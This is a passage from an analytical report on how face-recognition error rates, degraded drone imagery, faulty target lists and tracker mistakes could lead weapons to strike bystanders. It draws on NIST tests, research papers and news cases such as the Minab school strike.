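The FMR could rise to one in 10,000 because the images are poor or because someone has lowered the threshold to avoid missing the target. Alerts are then right slightly less than half the time. In the last row, the software is as good as in the row above, but the intelligence is worse. There is only a 10% chance that the man is there, and about 92% of alerts are wrong. A commander who trusts a match because the software performed well on an earlier mission may be overlooking that the earlier mission had better intelligence.

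A high base rate has the opposite effect. If 100 of the 10,000 people on the road were on the army's list of 1,000, it would get about 90 correct alerts and still only 10 false ones, so 90% would be right. The same camera and software can therefore work well at the gate of an enemy barracks and badly on a road full of refugees. (These figures leave out mistakes in the list itself.)

Shops have run into the base-rate problem. Very few of a shop's customers are on its watchlist, and any alert the others trigger is false. Grother cites the US Federal Trade Commission's finding that the system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid "generated thousands of false-positive matches".

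The percentages in the table are averages over many alerts, but a drone that dives at its first match acts on only one. At the third row's FMR of one in 10,000, if the target is certainly present and people pass the camera in random order, the drone hits the target in about 57% of missions, hits a bystander in about 39% and finds no match in the remaining 4%. If there is only a 10% chance that the target is present, it hits him in 6% of missions, hits a bystander in 61% and does not attack in 33%. It hits about ten bystanders for every target because on most missions it keeps scanning until somebody matches.

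An alert can become less likely to be right the longer operators wait for it. Suppose intelligence suggests an even chance that a man has moved to a town, where he would walk through the market every day. On the first day, with 10,000 other visitors and an FMR of one in 10,000, about 31% of alerts would be right. If the day passes without an alert, the chance that he lives there falls from 50% to about 9%, because the software would probably have recognised him. An alert from a new crowd on the second day is then only about 8% likely to be right, though the operators may feel that their patience has paid off.

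### Many frames, many chances

The calculations so far assume one photograph of each passer-by. A video camera recording 30 frames a second takes 300 pictures of someone in view for ten seconds, and the software may compare each of them with the target list. If the errors in different frames were independent, every bystander would have 300 chances of a false match. In the best case in the table, the expected number of false alerts would rise from 0.01 to 3. The share of alerts that were correct would fall from 99% to about 25%, even if the extra frames guaranteed that the software would recognise the target.

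Errors in consecutive frames are correlated, because frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical. A close lookalike will match in most frames, repeating the same mistake. Another bystander may match only in the frame where he blinks or a shadow crosses his face, a moment that a single photograph would probably have missed. The number of false alerts therefore lies between 0.01 and 3, and an FMR measured on single photographs is not enough to narrow that range.

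Designers can reduce the danger by requiring a match in several frames, or by averaging the templates from a whole sequence before comparing them. Either method should remove most false matches that occur by chance in a single frame, but neither protects someone who resembles the target in every frame, such as a brother.

### What NIST's tests have found

The software can achieve a lower FMR than the one in a million used above. In the 2021 update, Grother and colleagues searched a list of 12 million mugshots for 331,201 people who were not on it, making almost 4 trillion comparisons. At a threshold where one search in 400 returned a false match, the searches produced 828 false matches, which corresponds to an FMR of about one in 5 billion. They warn that converting search results to an FMR in this way makes sense only for algorithms that compare the face with each entry in turn.

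At that FMR, the army with 1,000 people on its list and 10,000 on the road would expect about one false alert every 500 days. Good software with good photographs can therefore make chance matches between strangers very rare. Most of the pictures in that test were excellent, taken with an attendant present and a cooperative subject. A drone's pictures will usually be worse, and poor images can increase both false matches and misses.

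When Grother and colleagues raised the threshold further, so that only one search in 1,000 returned a false match, the two most accurate algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were on the list, and all the others they plotted missed more than 8%. At this level, the scores of true matches from old or poor photographs overlapped with those of twins and lookalikes, so no threshold could separate them, a problem that searches using all ten fingerprints do not have.

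The results look far better without a threshold. In the 2019 edition, Grother and colleagues had the software return the 50 most similar faces from a list of 12 million people, most with several photographs. The two best algorithms left the right person out of those 50 in fewer than 0.1% of searches. But in at least 5% of images, the right person often came first with a score too weak to distinguish it from a false match. Such a result is still useful to a police analyst with time to look through the candidates, but not in a weapon that requires a clear yes or no.

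| NIST result | Photographs | People on the list | Searches for unlisted people that return a match | Listed people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 edition, two best algorithms | Mugshots | 12 million | All (no threshold, 50 candidates) | Under 0.1% |
| 2021 update, two best algorithms | Mugshots | 12 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3% to 5% |
| 2026 talk, Clearview AI's algorithm of 2024 | Border photographs taken ten years apart | 1.6 million | 1 in 1,000, for men aged 30 to 45 | 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys first photographed in their early teens |

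The last row comes from Grother's talk in June 2026 and describes an unusually hard case, because faces change quickly in adolescence. The software was most accurate for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60, and some other algorithms did much better than Clearview AI's. The case still matters for targeting because the only photograph of a 24-year-old fighter may come from a school identity card.

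Facial recognition algorithms have improved a great deal. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2014 gave them a score that 48% of pairs of strangers would reach, and another gave them a score that 0.2% would reach. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would reach. A single example is weak evidence of average accuracy, but this one shows that a sound way to interpret a score is to ask how often two different people would score as high.

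The latest rankings give the least detail. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier of biometric systems, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. A 40% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%, and the difference matters to anyone planning to rely on the software. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* put the Japanese company NEC's error rate on the 12 million mugshots at 0.07% in April 2025. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) had reported a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC. The two figures measure progress only if NIST used the same photographs and threshold for both.

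The tests also change. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* reports that the agency has split its Face Recognition Vendor Test in two, and the recognition part is now called FRTE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, NIST closed the programme in July 2025 and planned to reopen it on 8 September with new computers and new sets of photographs. Results from before and after the closure may therefore not be comparable.

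Grother argues that a face search today will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, and the photograph is fairly new, unmanipulated and reasonably clear. He adds caveats about twins, covered faces and attacks. The most important of these conditions for bystanders' safety is that the person is in the database. A bystander is not in it, so the only correct result for him is no match. The 100% figure measures only how often a search finds people who are in the database. Software that finds every wanted person who walks past can still flag dozens of people who are not wanted.

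### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

RealNetworks has advertised an accuracy of 98.85% for SAFR, the software it adapted for Air Force drones. This could mean that the software misses 1.15% of the people it should recognise, so a buyer cannot infer that 1.15% of alerts will be false. At that same miss rate, the army in the example would get about 10 false alerts a day with an FMR of one in a million and about 950 with an FMR of one in 10,000.

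Alternatively, the 1.15% could be the share of comparisons between different people that produce a false match. Then nearly all of the 10,000 people on the road would match somebody on the list. The 98.85% figure could therefore mean anywhere from 10 to 10,000 false alerts a day.

Accuracy figures near 99% often come from tests that are much easier than searching a crowd. Grother and colleagues criticise Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular academic benchmark, for this reason. It uses one-to-one comparisons and in effect scores algorithms at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal, which allows a very high false match rate. An algorithm with both error rates at about 1% does well on this benchmark but would be useless with a list of 1,000 people.

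A company's software can also perform very differently from one test to another. In a chart in the 2021 update, Grother and colleagues ranked 49 algorithms by the share of listed people each missed when 1% of searches for unlisted people returned a match. RealNetworks' entry came last. That entry is more than five years old and may not be the version the company sold to the Air Force, so the ranking does not show how SAFR performs now. To estimate the false alerts from any such product, a buyer needs the length of the target list, the number of people likely to pass the camera, and the product's false match rate at the threshold the weapon will use, measured on images like those the camera will take.

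## Why error rates in the field differ from test results

NIST's lowest error rates come from mugshots of people who stand still and face the camera. A drone films people from a distance and from above while they walk, and few look up. The poor images mainly cause the system to miss people it should recognise. False matches depend more on who is in the crowd and on whether operators lower the match threshold to make up for the misses. A good test result can therefore understate both error rates.

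### What poor images do to a face template

The number of pixels across a face depends as much on the camera's lens as on its distance. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) calculates that at 100 metres a camera with a 600-millimetre telephoto lens records 118 pixels between a person's eyes, while a phone at double zoom records six. Software can enlarge the phone's picture to the size the network expects, but this adds no detail. The network still produces a template from coarse features such as the shape of the jaw and the shadows around the eyes. That template differs from the one it computed from a sharp photograph of the same man, so their similarity score falls and the drone fails to recognise him.

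When a camera looks down at a steep angle, the brow covers part of the eyes, the nose covers the upper lip, and the whole face looks shorter. The alignment step rotates and scales the face but does not undo this foreshortening. Motion blur smears fine detail when the person moves or the drone shakes. Air turbulence makes parts of a face shift and blur separately from one frame to the next. *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) attributes this turbulence to temperature differences in the air. All three problems mainly cause misses.

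Darkness also causes misses, because the camera records less contrast and more noise. NIST's web page *FRTE Demographics* explains that underexposure raises the miss rate for dark-skinned people and overexposure raises it for fair-skinned people.

Scarves, helmets and sunglasses hide facial features, which lowers the score when two images show the same person. They also add features, which could in principle raise the score of two strangers. NIST mentions reflections and glasses as possible causes of false matches, though only in particular algorithms. Injury and ageing change the face itself, so the new template differs more from the old one. Corsight's software had this problem with the injured dead of 7 October, and Clearview AI's had it with people first photographed in their early teens. These changes too mostly cause misses, because a wound or ten years of ageing does not usually make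 someone look like a particular stranger.

Poor images may even reduce false matches. *Automatic Face Image Quality Prediction* (2017) points out that a poor image can get low similarity scores against everyone, including strangers. In its tests, removing the quarter of images that people had rated worst slightly raised the false match rate of one commercial product.

### Why a threshold set on good images fails on bad ones

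An operator has to choose a threshold before knowing how bad the images will be. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the images are worse than expected. They used mugshots to search lists of 2,500 to about 13,000 people, with a network designed to cope with poor images. They set the threshold on sharp photographs, then shrank the search photographs to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels, enlarged them again and repeated the searches.

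| Search photographs | Threshold | Listed people accepted | Unlisted people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.495 | 99% to 99.8% | 99.7% to 99.9% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 0.495 | 23% to 44% | 100% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.495 | 0.6% to 1.7% | 100% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Lowered to about 0.3 | 63% to 72% | 62% to 72% |

With the original threshold, the software recognized very few listed people in the worst images, but it posed no danger to unlisted people. Lowering the threshold restored most of the matches, but about a third of unlisted people then matched somebody on the list. The software also gave the wrong name to between 16% and 34% of the listed people it accepted. The researchers had chosen the lower threshold to balance missed matches and false matches, which would be reckless in a weapon. No other threshold would have done much better, because the scores of true matches and strangers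 overlapped heavily on these images.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* that blur and low resolution can greatly increase false identifications. But they used no threshold. They counted an error whenever a stranger on the list scored higher than the right person, which happens more often as the right person's score falls. The same blurred picture can therefore cause a drone with a high threshold to miss its target and an analyst's search without a threshold to rank a stranger first. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) suggests that some wrongful arrests happened because police trusted a search from surveillance footage as if it had started from a mugshot.

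Pangelinan and colleagues propose a safer method: ten separately trained networks search the list, and the system accepts a result only if all ten rank the same person first. On the worst images, the system accepted a result for only 28% to 46% of listed people, but at least 97% of those results were correct. It also rejected about 98% of unlisted people. For a weapon, this is a much better compromise than a lower threshold, though in a crowd of 10,000 unlisted people the system would still wrongly accept about 200. The researchers also blurred good photographs artificially and used only pictures of Black men, so the experiment is better evidence of the mechanism than of the error rates to expect in the field.

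Some changes to the images raise the similarity scores between different people. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tested thresholds that should have produced false matches in 1% of comparisons. On tightly cropped faces, the actual rate was between 0.8% and 2%. On whole photographs, it was between 2.3% and 5.4%, because pictures of different people had similar backgrounds and framing. An army could have a similar problem if it filled its target list with stills from a checkpoint camera and then searched for those people with the same camera.

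Even a drone that works at close range can need a different threshold from the one a benchmark suggests. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) describes a drone that follows its enrolled operator from about a metre away and obeys only that person's hand signals. On a standard set of photographs, the false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 0.32% at a threshold of 0.18. The drone's builders set the threshold to 0.55 for flight to leave a wider margin against impostors, so the 0.32% figure does not describe its error rates in flight.

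### Measured results at long range and from the air

Most of the evidence on recognition from drones comes from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a four-year programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025), many agencies need to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from towers and drones at downward angles of 20 degrees or more. The programme's researchers filmed volunteers from up to 1,000 metres away, from drones up to 400 metres high and at angles of up to 50 degrees.

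In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) used this footage to test FarSight, which combines face, gait and body shape. They set the threshold so that 1% of people not on the list matched someone on it. In difficult footage where the face was visible, FarSight missed 57% of the listed people using the face alone and 45% using all three. When the face was hidden or too small, the combined system missed 69%.

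The figure for faces alone is the most relevant to a drone whose operators have only a photograph of their target. Gait and body shape help when the list includes video of the person walking. An army may have such video of a prisoner it once held, but probably not of a man it knows only from an identity card.

| Test | Images | False match setting | Listed people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FarSight, face only | Long range, elevated cameras and drones | 1% of unlisted people match | 57% |
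| FarSight, face, gait and body | Same | Same | 45% |
| NIST comparison of four systems, 2025 | Same, with better list photographs | Same | 32% to 66% |
| GaitFace, zoom lens | 100 metres | 0.1% or 1% of comparisons | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| GaitFace, no zoom, 40 frames combined | 100 metres, ground level | 1% of comparisons | About 20% at best |

Liu and colleagues also report the NIST comparison, in which FarSight had the lowest miss rate, 32%, and two commercial systems had rates of 53% and 66%. They note that the lists in this test included mugshot-like pictures, which often improve the results.

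All the BRIAR results in the table allow many false matches. The lists in NIST's test averaged about 560 people. If the software compares a face with each entry in turn, a 1% chance of matching somebody on such a list means a false match rate of about one in 56,000. Apple gives a rate of one in a million for its phones. Raising the threshold enough to match Apple's rate would make these systems miss even more people.

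The last two rows of the table show how much the lens matters. *GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) compared footage of 70 volunteers with selfies they had taken indoors. At 100 metres with a zoom lens, faces were about 210 pixels wide and all four recognition models worked well. Without zoom, faces were 18 pixels wide, and the best models missed about a fifth of people even after combining 40 frames and using ten enrolment pictures.

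A camera without zoom on the third floor did far worse. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, both were between 37% and 44%, compared with 50% for guessing. At 100 metres, a camera 10 metres up looks down at only about 6 degrees, so the angle alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Komaty and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of resolution, but they report the same average face size for both positions, so something else may have contributed.

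Turbulence also limits range, and a longer lens cannot fix this. Hom and colleagues report that in NIST's video test, software could recognise cooperative people at 300 metres through strong turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. Before relying on the 1-kilometre range that RealNetworks advertises for SAFR, a buyer would need to know how hot and turbulent the air was and how many people the software missed.

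At shorter range the technology has improved considerably. Hom and colleagues ran new software on footage from NIST's 2015 test, holding the number of false matches constant. The lowest miss rate fell from 35% to 5% in an airport concourse and from 24% to 3% in a sports arena. *TransFIRA+* (2026) reports that modern networks can still recognise many BRIAR frames that look bad to a person, so an operator should not assume that a grainy picture is useless. A long video also gives the software a chance to find a good frame.

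Developers also try to repair images before matching them. Liu and colleagues trained software to remove turbulence from video, which reduced misses in one test from 52.4% to 49.9%. They warn that restoration can invent facial features and so alter a person's apparent identity. The same risk applies to software that turns a face seen from above into a frontal view. *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers* (2026) reports that this raised identification accuracy by up to 82% relative to a baseline, which may have been low. The drone was 3 to 5 metres up and 2 to 17 metres away, close enough for a person to hear it. If the software fills in a hidden chin with a typical one, it may make two men look more alike and so raise the risk of a false match, which matters more in a weapon than a missed match.

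A small drone may also lack the computing power to run the best software. FarSight processes seven frames a second on a powerful workstation graphics card. An army that puts a smaller model on the drone has to test that model, since FarSight's results will not apply to it.

### Infrared images and ordinary photographs

At night a drone may have to compare an infrared image with a target list of ordinary photographs. Short-wave infrared cameras mostly record reflected light, so their pictures resemble black-and-white photographs, though skin looks darker. Mid-wave and long-wave cameras record heat given off by the skin. Eyebrows, lips and pupils stand out less in these heat images, which also show warm and cool patches that do not appear in photographs and that change with exercise and the weather.

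A network trained on ordinary photographs produces very different templates from a man's heat image and his passport photograph, so it usually fails to match them. Developers can train the network on pairs of heat images and photographs, or convert the heat image into an artificial photograph before matching. Conversion adds details that the camera did not record.

*AttriBE* (2026) uses video of 251 people in visible light and all three infrared bands, some of it from long range. Its experiments test body recognition, so they do not measure how often a system would miss or confuse faces at night. A threshold that developers chose for daylight images may not give the same error rates in infrared.

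### Differences between groups of people

False matches also occur between excellent photographs, and more often in some groups than in others. In a 2019 report, NIST found that groups differed much more in false matches than in misses. Most algorithms produced more false matches among women than men, among the oldest and youngest people than among those in between, and among people from Africa and East Asia than among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did not produce more false matches for East Asian faces. According to *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, which summarises NIST's work on the subject, the false positive identification rate could differ between groups by a factor of 10 or even 100.

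A small difference in scores can produce such a large factor. In the earlier invented example of bell curves, a threshold of 0.4 produced one false match in 32,000 comparisons. If the network saw few faces from one region during training and gives strangers from there an average score of 0.1 instead of 0, the same threshold produces one false match in 740 comparisons, about 43 times the earlier rate.

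NIST's 2019 results also gave grounds for optimism. NIST reported that the algorithms that treated groups most equally in list searches were among the most accurate. According to the report's summary, reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), some highly accurate algorithms had no detectable differences in false matches. Software has become much more accurate since then, so a hundredfold gap is a poor assumption for a leading product today. The main limitation is that NIST ran these searches on US mugshots, so an army would still have to check for differences among the people it expects to film.

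NIST now publishes a table, last updated in March 2025, showing how each algorithm's false match rate in one-to-one comparisons differs between groups of people. NIST divides people into 50 groups by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth, and sets one threshold for everybody, at an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. For each algorithm, the table gives the rates in the best and worst groups and the ratio between them. An average over all 50 groups would hide the rate for the group a weapon might be used against.

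Old software is a separate risk. Face recognition has broadly become more accurate, but in his 2026 talk, Grother lists the continued use of outdated algorithms among its dangers. Weapons can stay in service for decades, and a drone still running its original model may have differences in error rates between groups that newer products have largely eliminated.

Error rates also differ between demographic groups outside the laboratory. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that US regulators found higher false-positive rates in Rite Aid stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The cause may have been the algorithm, the cameras, the watchlist or how staff used the system. Poor images can widen gaps that are small in good ones. Bhatta and colleagues found that with heavy blur or low resolution, the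 gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African Americans and white Americans.

### When the list and the crowd come from one population

Even an algorithm that treats every group equally will mistake two people from the same group for each other more often than two people from different groups. Two men of the same age and origin are more likely to share a face shape, skin tone and hairline than two random people. NIST therefore compares only people of the same sex, age group and region in its table. A supplier who includes comparisons between old women and young men can advertise a much lower false match rate without improving the software.

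A false match rate measured on random pairs of people can be much lower than the rate among people from the same group. As a simplified example, suppose a supplier advertises a rate of one in a million, based on random pairs drawn equally from 50 groups. Only one pair in 50 comes from the same group. If all the false matches occur in those pairs, the rate within a group is 50 times the advertised one, or one in 20,000.

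The army described earlier, with 1,000 people on its list and 10,000 on the road, would expect about 10 false alerts based on the advertised rate. But if everyone on the list and 2,000 of the passers-by are young local men, each of those passers-by has about a 5% chance of a false match, and the army should expect about 98 false alerts. All of them would be for young men, whom soldiers are already most likely to suspect. The women, children and old men on the road would almost never be falsely matched.

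These figures exaggerate the effect somewhat, because real algorithms also confuse people from neighbouring age groups and regions. But the direction of the effect is clear, and NIST warns that differences between groups matter more in a search when the affected group is both on the list and among the people searched. This is usually the case in war, because an armed group often recruits from the population it lives among, so its members and the civilians around them may share age, origin and relatives.

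### Disability and facial difference

The strongest measurements of how a disability affects face recognition concern Down syndrome. In *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome*, Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues (2024) tested five algorithms, two of them commercial, on pictures of 98 people with the syndrome, taken from YouTube videos. The pictures were as good as those in an ordinary set of celebrity photographs, but all five algorithms gave much higher similarity scores to pairs of different people with Down syndrome than to pairs of different people in the celebrity set.

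With one widely used algorithm, AdaFace, a threshold of 0.20 produced one false match per 1,000 comparisons among the celebrities. Pairs of different people with Down syndrome scored 0.16 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If these scores follow a bell curve, the same threshold would falsely match about a third of the pairs. To restore the rate of one false match in 1,000, the researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.48. Some of the 98 people appeared in the same videos, so shared lighting may have raised a few of the scores, but this is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

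The high scores occurred between people who both had Down syndrome, so they do not mean that a weapon would confuse someone with the condition with an arbitrary militant. Few target lists are likely to include anyone who has it. In a war, it is more worrying that injuries may have a similar effect. Two men with severe burns may share scars and missing features that were rare in the network's training data, and fighters and civilians in the same town may both have such injuries. The study did not measure this effect, but the possibility is a reason to test for it.

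Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher in Geneva, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Body Does Not Lie, or Does It?* that biometric systems often fail to register people with disabilities or give them a low-confidence match, and that soldiers may treat an ambiguous result as a sign of a threat. Her article gives no error rates. A failed match should protect a person from a drone that attacks only people it matches to a target list, but it could get them detained at a checkpoint where soldiers use face recognition to clear civilians.

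Greipl recommends training data that include more people with disabilities, thresholds that adapt to the person, and other ways to identify people when one measurement fails. Adaptive thresholds need care in a weapon, because lowering the threshold for people the software often misses would expose them to more false matches. Raising it for a group whose members resemble each other protects them from such matches.

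### What a realistic test would have to reproduce

A test that predicts a weapon's error rates would have to use the same camera, lens and software as the weapon, at the heights and distances of a real mission. The testers would have to film in heat, haze, darkness and wind, since results from a clear morning poorly predict those from a hot afternoon. They would also have to fix the threshold before the test, because choosing the best one after seeing the results uses information that will not be available in the field.

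The photographs on the list matter as much as the footage. Operators may have only an old identity card or a still from a video, while testers usually have several recent portraits. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (Aykac, Brogan and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial solution. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory divided BRIAR footage into separate tests for conditions such as drone filming, long-range cameras and turbulence. But each volunteer took part on only one day, so the footage cannot show the effect of ageing. The drone test had 44 people, compared with more than 220 in each of the other tests.

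The people in test footage should resemble those a weapon would encounter, including relatives of people on the target list and strangers of the same age, sex and origin. Most of them should not be on the list, because a false match can lead a weapon to kill a bystander. They should also behave naturally, walking in groups, turning away and covering their faces against sun or dust. Aykac and colleagues cut their footage into clips of one person carrying out one activity, which makes it easier to compare recognition software but leaves out crowded, confused scenes such as a market.

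Showing that false matches are rare requires testing many people. If testers make n independent comparisons between different people and see no false match, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million comparisons without a false match. Liu and colleagues had 424 people to recognise and about 1,100 on their lists, so they could compare fewer than half a million pairs of different people. Even if they had found no false matches, they could not have ruled out a rate of one in 200,000.

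Comparing 3,000 bystanders with a list of 1,000 people would give three million pairs. Each person appears in many pairs, so the comparisons would not be fully independent, and a careful tester would want even more people. Filming the same volunteers for longer would not solve this, because a thousand clips of one man mostly retest how closely he happens to resemble the people on the list.

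## Failures outside the face matcher

A weapon could attack the wrong person even if its face matcher passed such a test. People compile the target list and set the match threshold, and other software tracks the recognised person until the strike. Any of these steps can go wrong while the matcher works as designed. No public record describes a weapon killing someone through such a failure after a face match, so the evidence comes from police work, tracking experiments and a missile strike on a building.

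### The wrong photograph

Suppose an army is hunting a bomb-maker, and his cousin's identity card has ended up in his file. An analyst copies the card's photograph onto the target list under the bomb-maker's name. When the drone finds the cousin, the software correctly gives him a very high similarity score, because he is the man in the photograph. The bomb-maker can walk past the same camera unnoticed. A more accurate matcher would increase the danger to the cousin, because it would recognise him more reliably.

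Photo-sorting software can spread a naming mistake. Google Photos, which Israeli officers used in Gaza, lets a user name a whole group of similar faces at once, so one wrong name is applied to every picture in the group. An officer who later checks one picture against the others will see the same name on all of them, so the check won't reveal the mistake.

An analyst can catch some of these errors by comparing the listed photograph with a picture of the bomb-maker from another source, such as a prison record. A low score would not prove a mix-up, but it is a good reason to hold the entry back. The check fails if both pictures come from the same mislabelled file. (An enemy with access to the list could also swap the photographs on purpose.)

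### People who do not belong on the list

Sometimes a person's photograph and name are right but the reason for listing them is wrong, as seems to have happened to the poet Mosab Abu Toha. An army can also widen its criteria. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal researcher Emelie Andersin cites insiders who said that the Israeli military had lowered the threshold for classing someone as a Hamas operative, so that police and civil defence workers counted. They were describing Lavender, a system that reportedly scored people on signs such as communication patterns. It recommended at least 37,000 targets in six weeks and had a reported error rate of 10%, which would mean about 3,700 wrong recommendations.

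Even a perfect face matcher would match people who were put on the target list by mistake. If 10% of the entries are wrong and everyone on the list is equally likely to pass the camera, 10% of matches will be to people who do not belong there. But fighters have a reason to avoid cameras, unlike civilians who don't know they are listed. If wrongly listed people are three times as likely to pass, they will account for 25% of matches even with a perfect matcher (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9)).

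### Old target data at Minab

The best-documented recent strike based on outdated target data did not involve facial recognition. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US Tomahawk strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found a targeting mistake. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next to it, and officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Sources gave similar explanations to Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026).

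An analyst had flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the LA Times. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database. There were also warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings, and two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

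Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame the people who compiled the target lists. A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), found that an unreleased Pentagon review also cited staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Both accounts could be true. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI could have amplified existing failures without creating the faulty intelligence. For example, software that processes a list faster can put more of its outdated entries in front of a commander each day. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab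 School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The public explanation therefore rests on preliminary findings and anonymous sources, but several news organisations agree that the target data was old.

A list of faces can go out of date in the same way, and the error may be harder to spot. A new satellite image can show that a naval building has become a school, but no photograph shows that a man has left an armed group. A match confirms his identity, but not that the rest of his file is still true. One safeguard would be an expiry date that removes an entry from the weapon until someone has reviewed it. Commanders could override that too, but they would have to deliberately restore the entry, whereas they can just ignore a warning.

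### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, where he had never been. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that software that searches about 19 million police mugshots had matched him to security footage of the burglar. Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin and no beard. The police held him for almost ten hours.

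The matcher was wrong, but it could pick Choudhury only because his photograph was in the database. Police had taken it in 2021, when they wrongly arrested him after someone attacked him on a night out. His solicitor notes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that the photograph was more than four years old at the time of the burglary. *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* (Gould, 2026) explains that British police can keep such photographs indefinitely, even of people they never charge, whereas the law strictly regulates DNA and fingerprints. The police took a second mugshot of Choudhury in January, which future searches could also match.

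Armies run the same kind of search when they try to identify a gunman in a video. If the database includes everyone their soldiers have photographed at checkpoints, an innocent man in it runs the same risk as Choudhury, but a false match could put him on a target list rather than in jail.

Other parts of the case don't carry over to war. A British mugshot database is a pool of possible suspects, and being in it does not authorise an arrest. Unlike a strike, the arrest also left time to correct the mistake. Choudhury said the officers who came to interview him knew he was not the suspect once they had compared the pictures.

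A column in BusinessDay reasonably uses the arrest to warn about armed drones, but it takes the comparison too far by blaming unrepresentative training data for both the arrest and errors in the strikes on Iran. Thames Valley Police, who had requested the arrest, told Choudhury that it "may have been the result of bias" in the software. At Minab, however, the reported cause was an old entry in a target database, which more diverse training photographs would not have corrected.

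### A threshold meant for something else

The British software's error rates also depend on its settings. Wilding and Booth cite research for the Home Office that found false positive rates of 5.5% for black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces "at certain settings". Someone has to choose the threshold, and the matcher will apply it even if it is badly chosen.

A weapon could have the wrong threshold because a technician left the supplier's default in place or copied a setting from a system that looks for lost children. A software update can also make the threshold wrong. In the earlier invented example, a threshold of 0.4 gave one false match in 32,000 comparisons. If an update replaces the network with one whose scores for strangers are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.1, the same threshold gives one false match in about 260. In a market with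 200 bystanders, the chance of at least one false match rises from 0.6% to about 54%. The new network may be better overall and just need a higher threshold.

The worst mistake would be to leave a drone without a match threshold, as in an investigator's search, because it would then find a "target" in any crowd. Engineers could guard against such mistakes by preventing the weapon from starting unless they have tested its network and threshold together.

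### When the tracker follows someone else

A drone often has to follow a person who has turned his face away. Software called a tracker numbers each person in the video and predicts where they will be in the next frame. It then assigns those numbers to the people it detects in that frame, using their positions and sometimes their appearance.

Suppose the drone recognises the wanted man as he walks east through the market, and the tracker labels him number 7. A stranger walking west passes between him and the camera. For half a second the detector finds only the stranger, who is standing where the tracker predicted number 7 would be, so the tracker gives him that number. When the two men separate, the tracker follows the stranger west as number 7 and gives the wanted man a new number, as if he had just arrived. If the drone then attacks number 7, it kills the stranger, and its log shows a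 correct face match for number 7.

Most identity switches happen when two tracked targets meet and overlap, according to *Multi-Object Tracking with Multiple Cues and Switcher-Aware Classification* (2019). *Deep Person Re-identification for Probabilistic Data Association in Multiple Pedestrian Tracking* (2018) describes a video of a group walking past a signpost, in which a tracker that used only position repeatedly moved ID numbers from one person to another. Comparing people's appearance as well prevented this. The method is weaker when people dress alike. *The P-DESTRE* (2020), which tested software on drone footage of pedestrians, found that similar clothing caused most false matches between people's bodies. Men in the same uniform would therefore be hard to tell apart.

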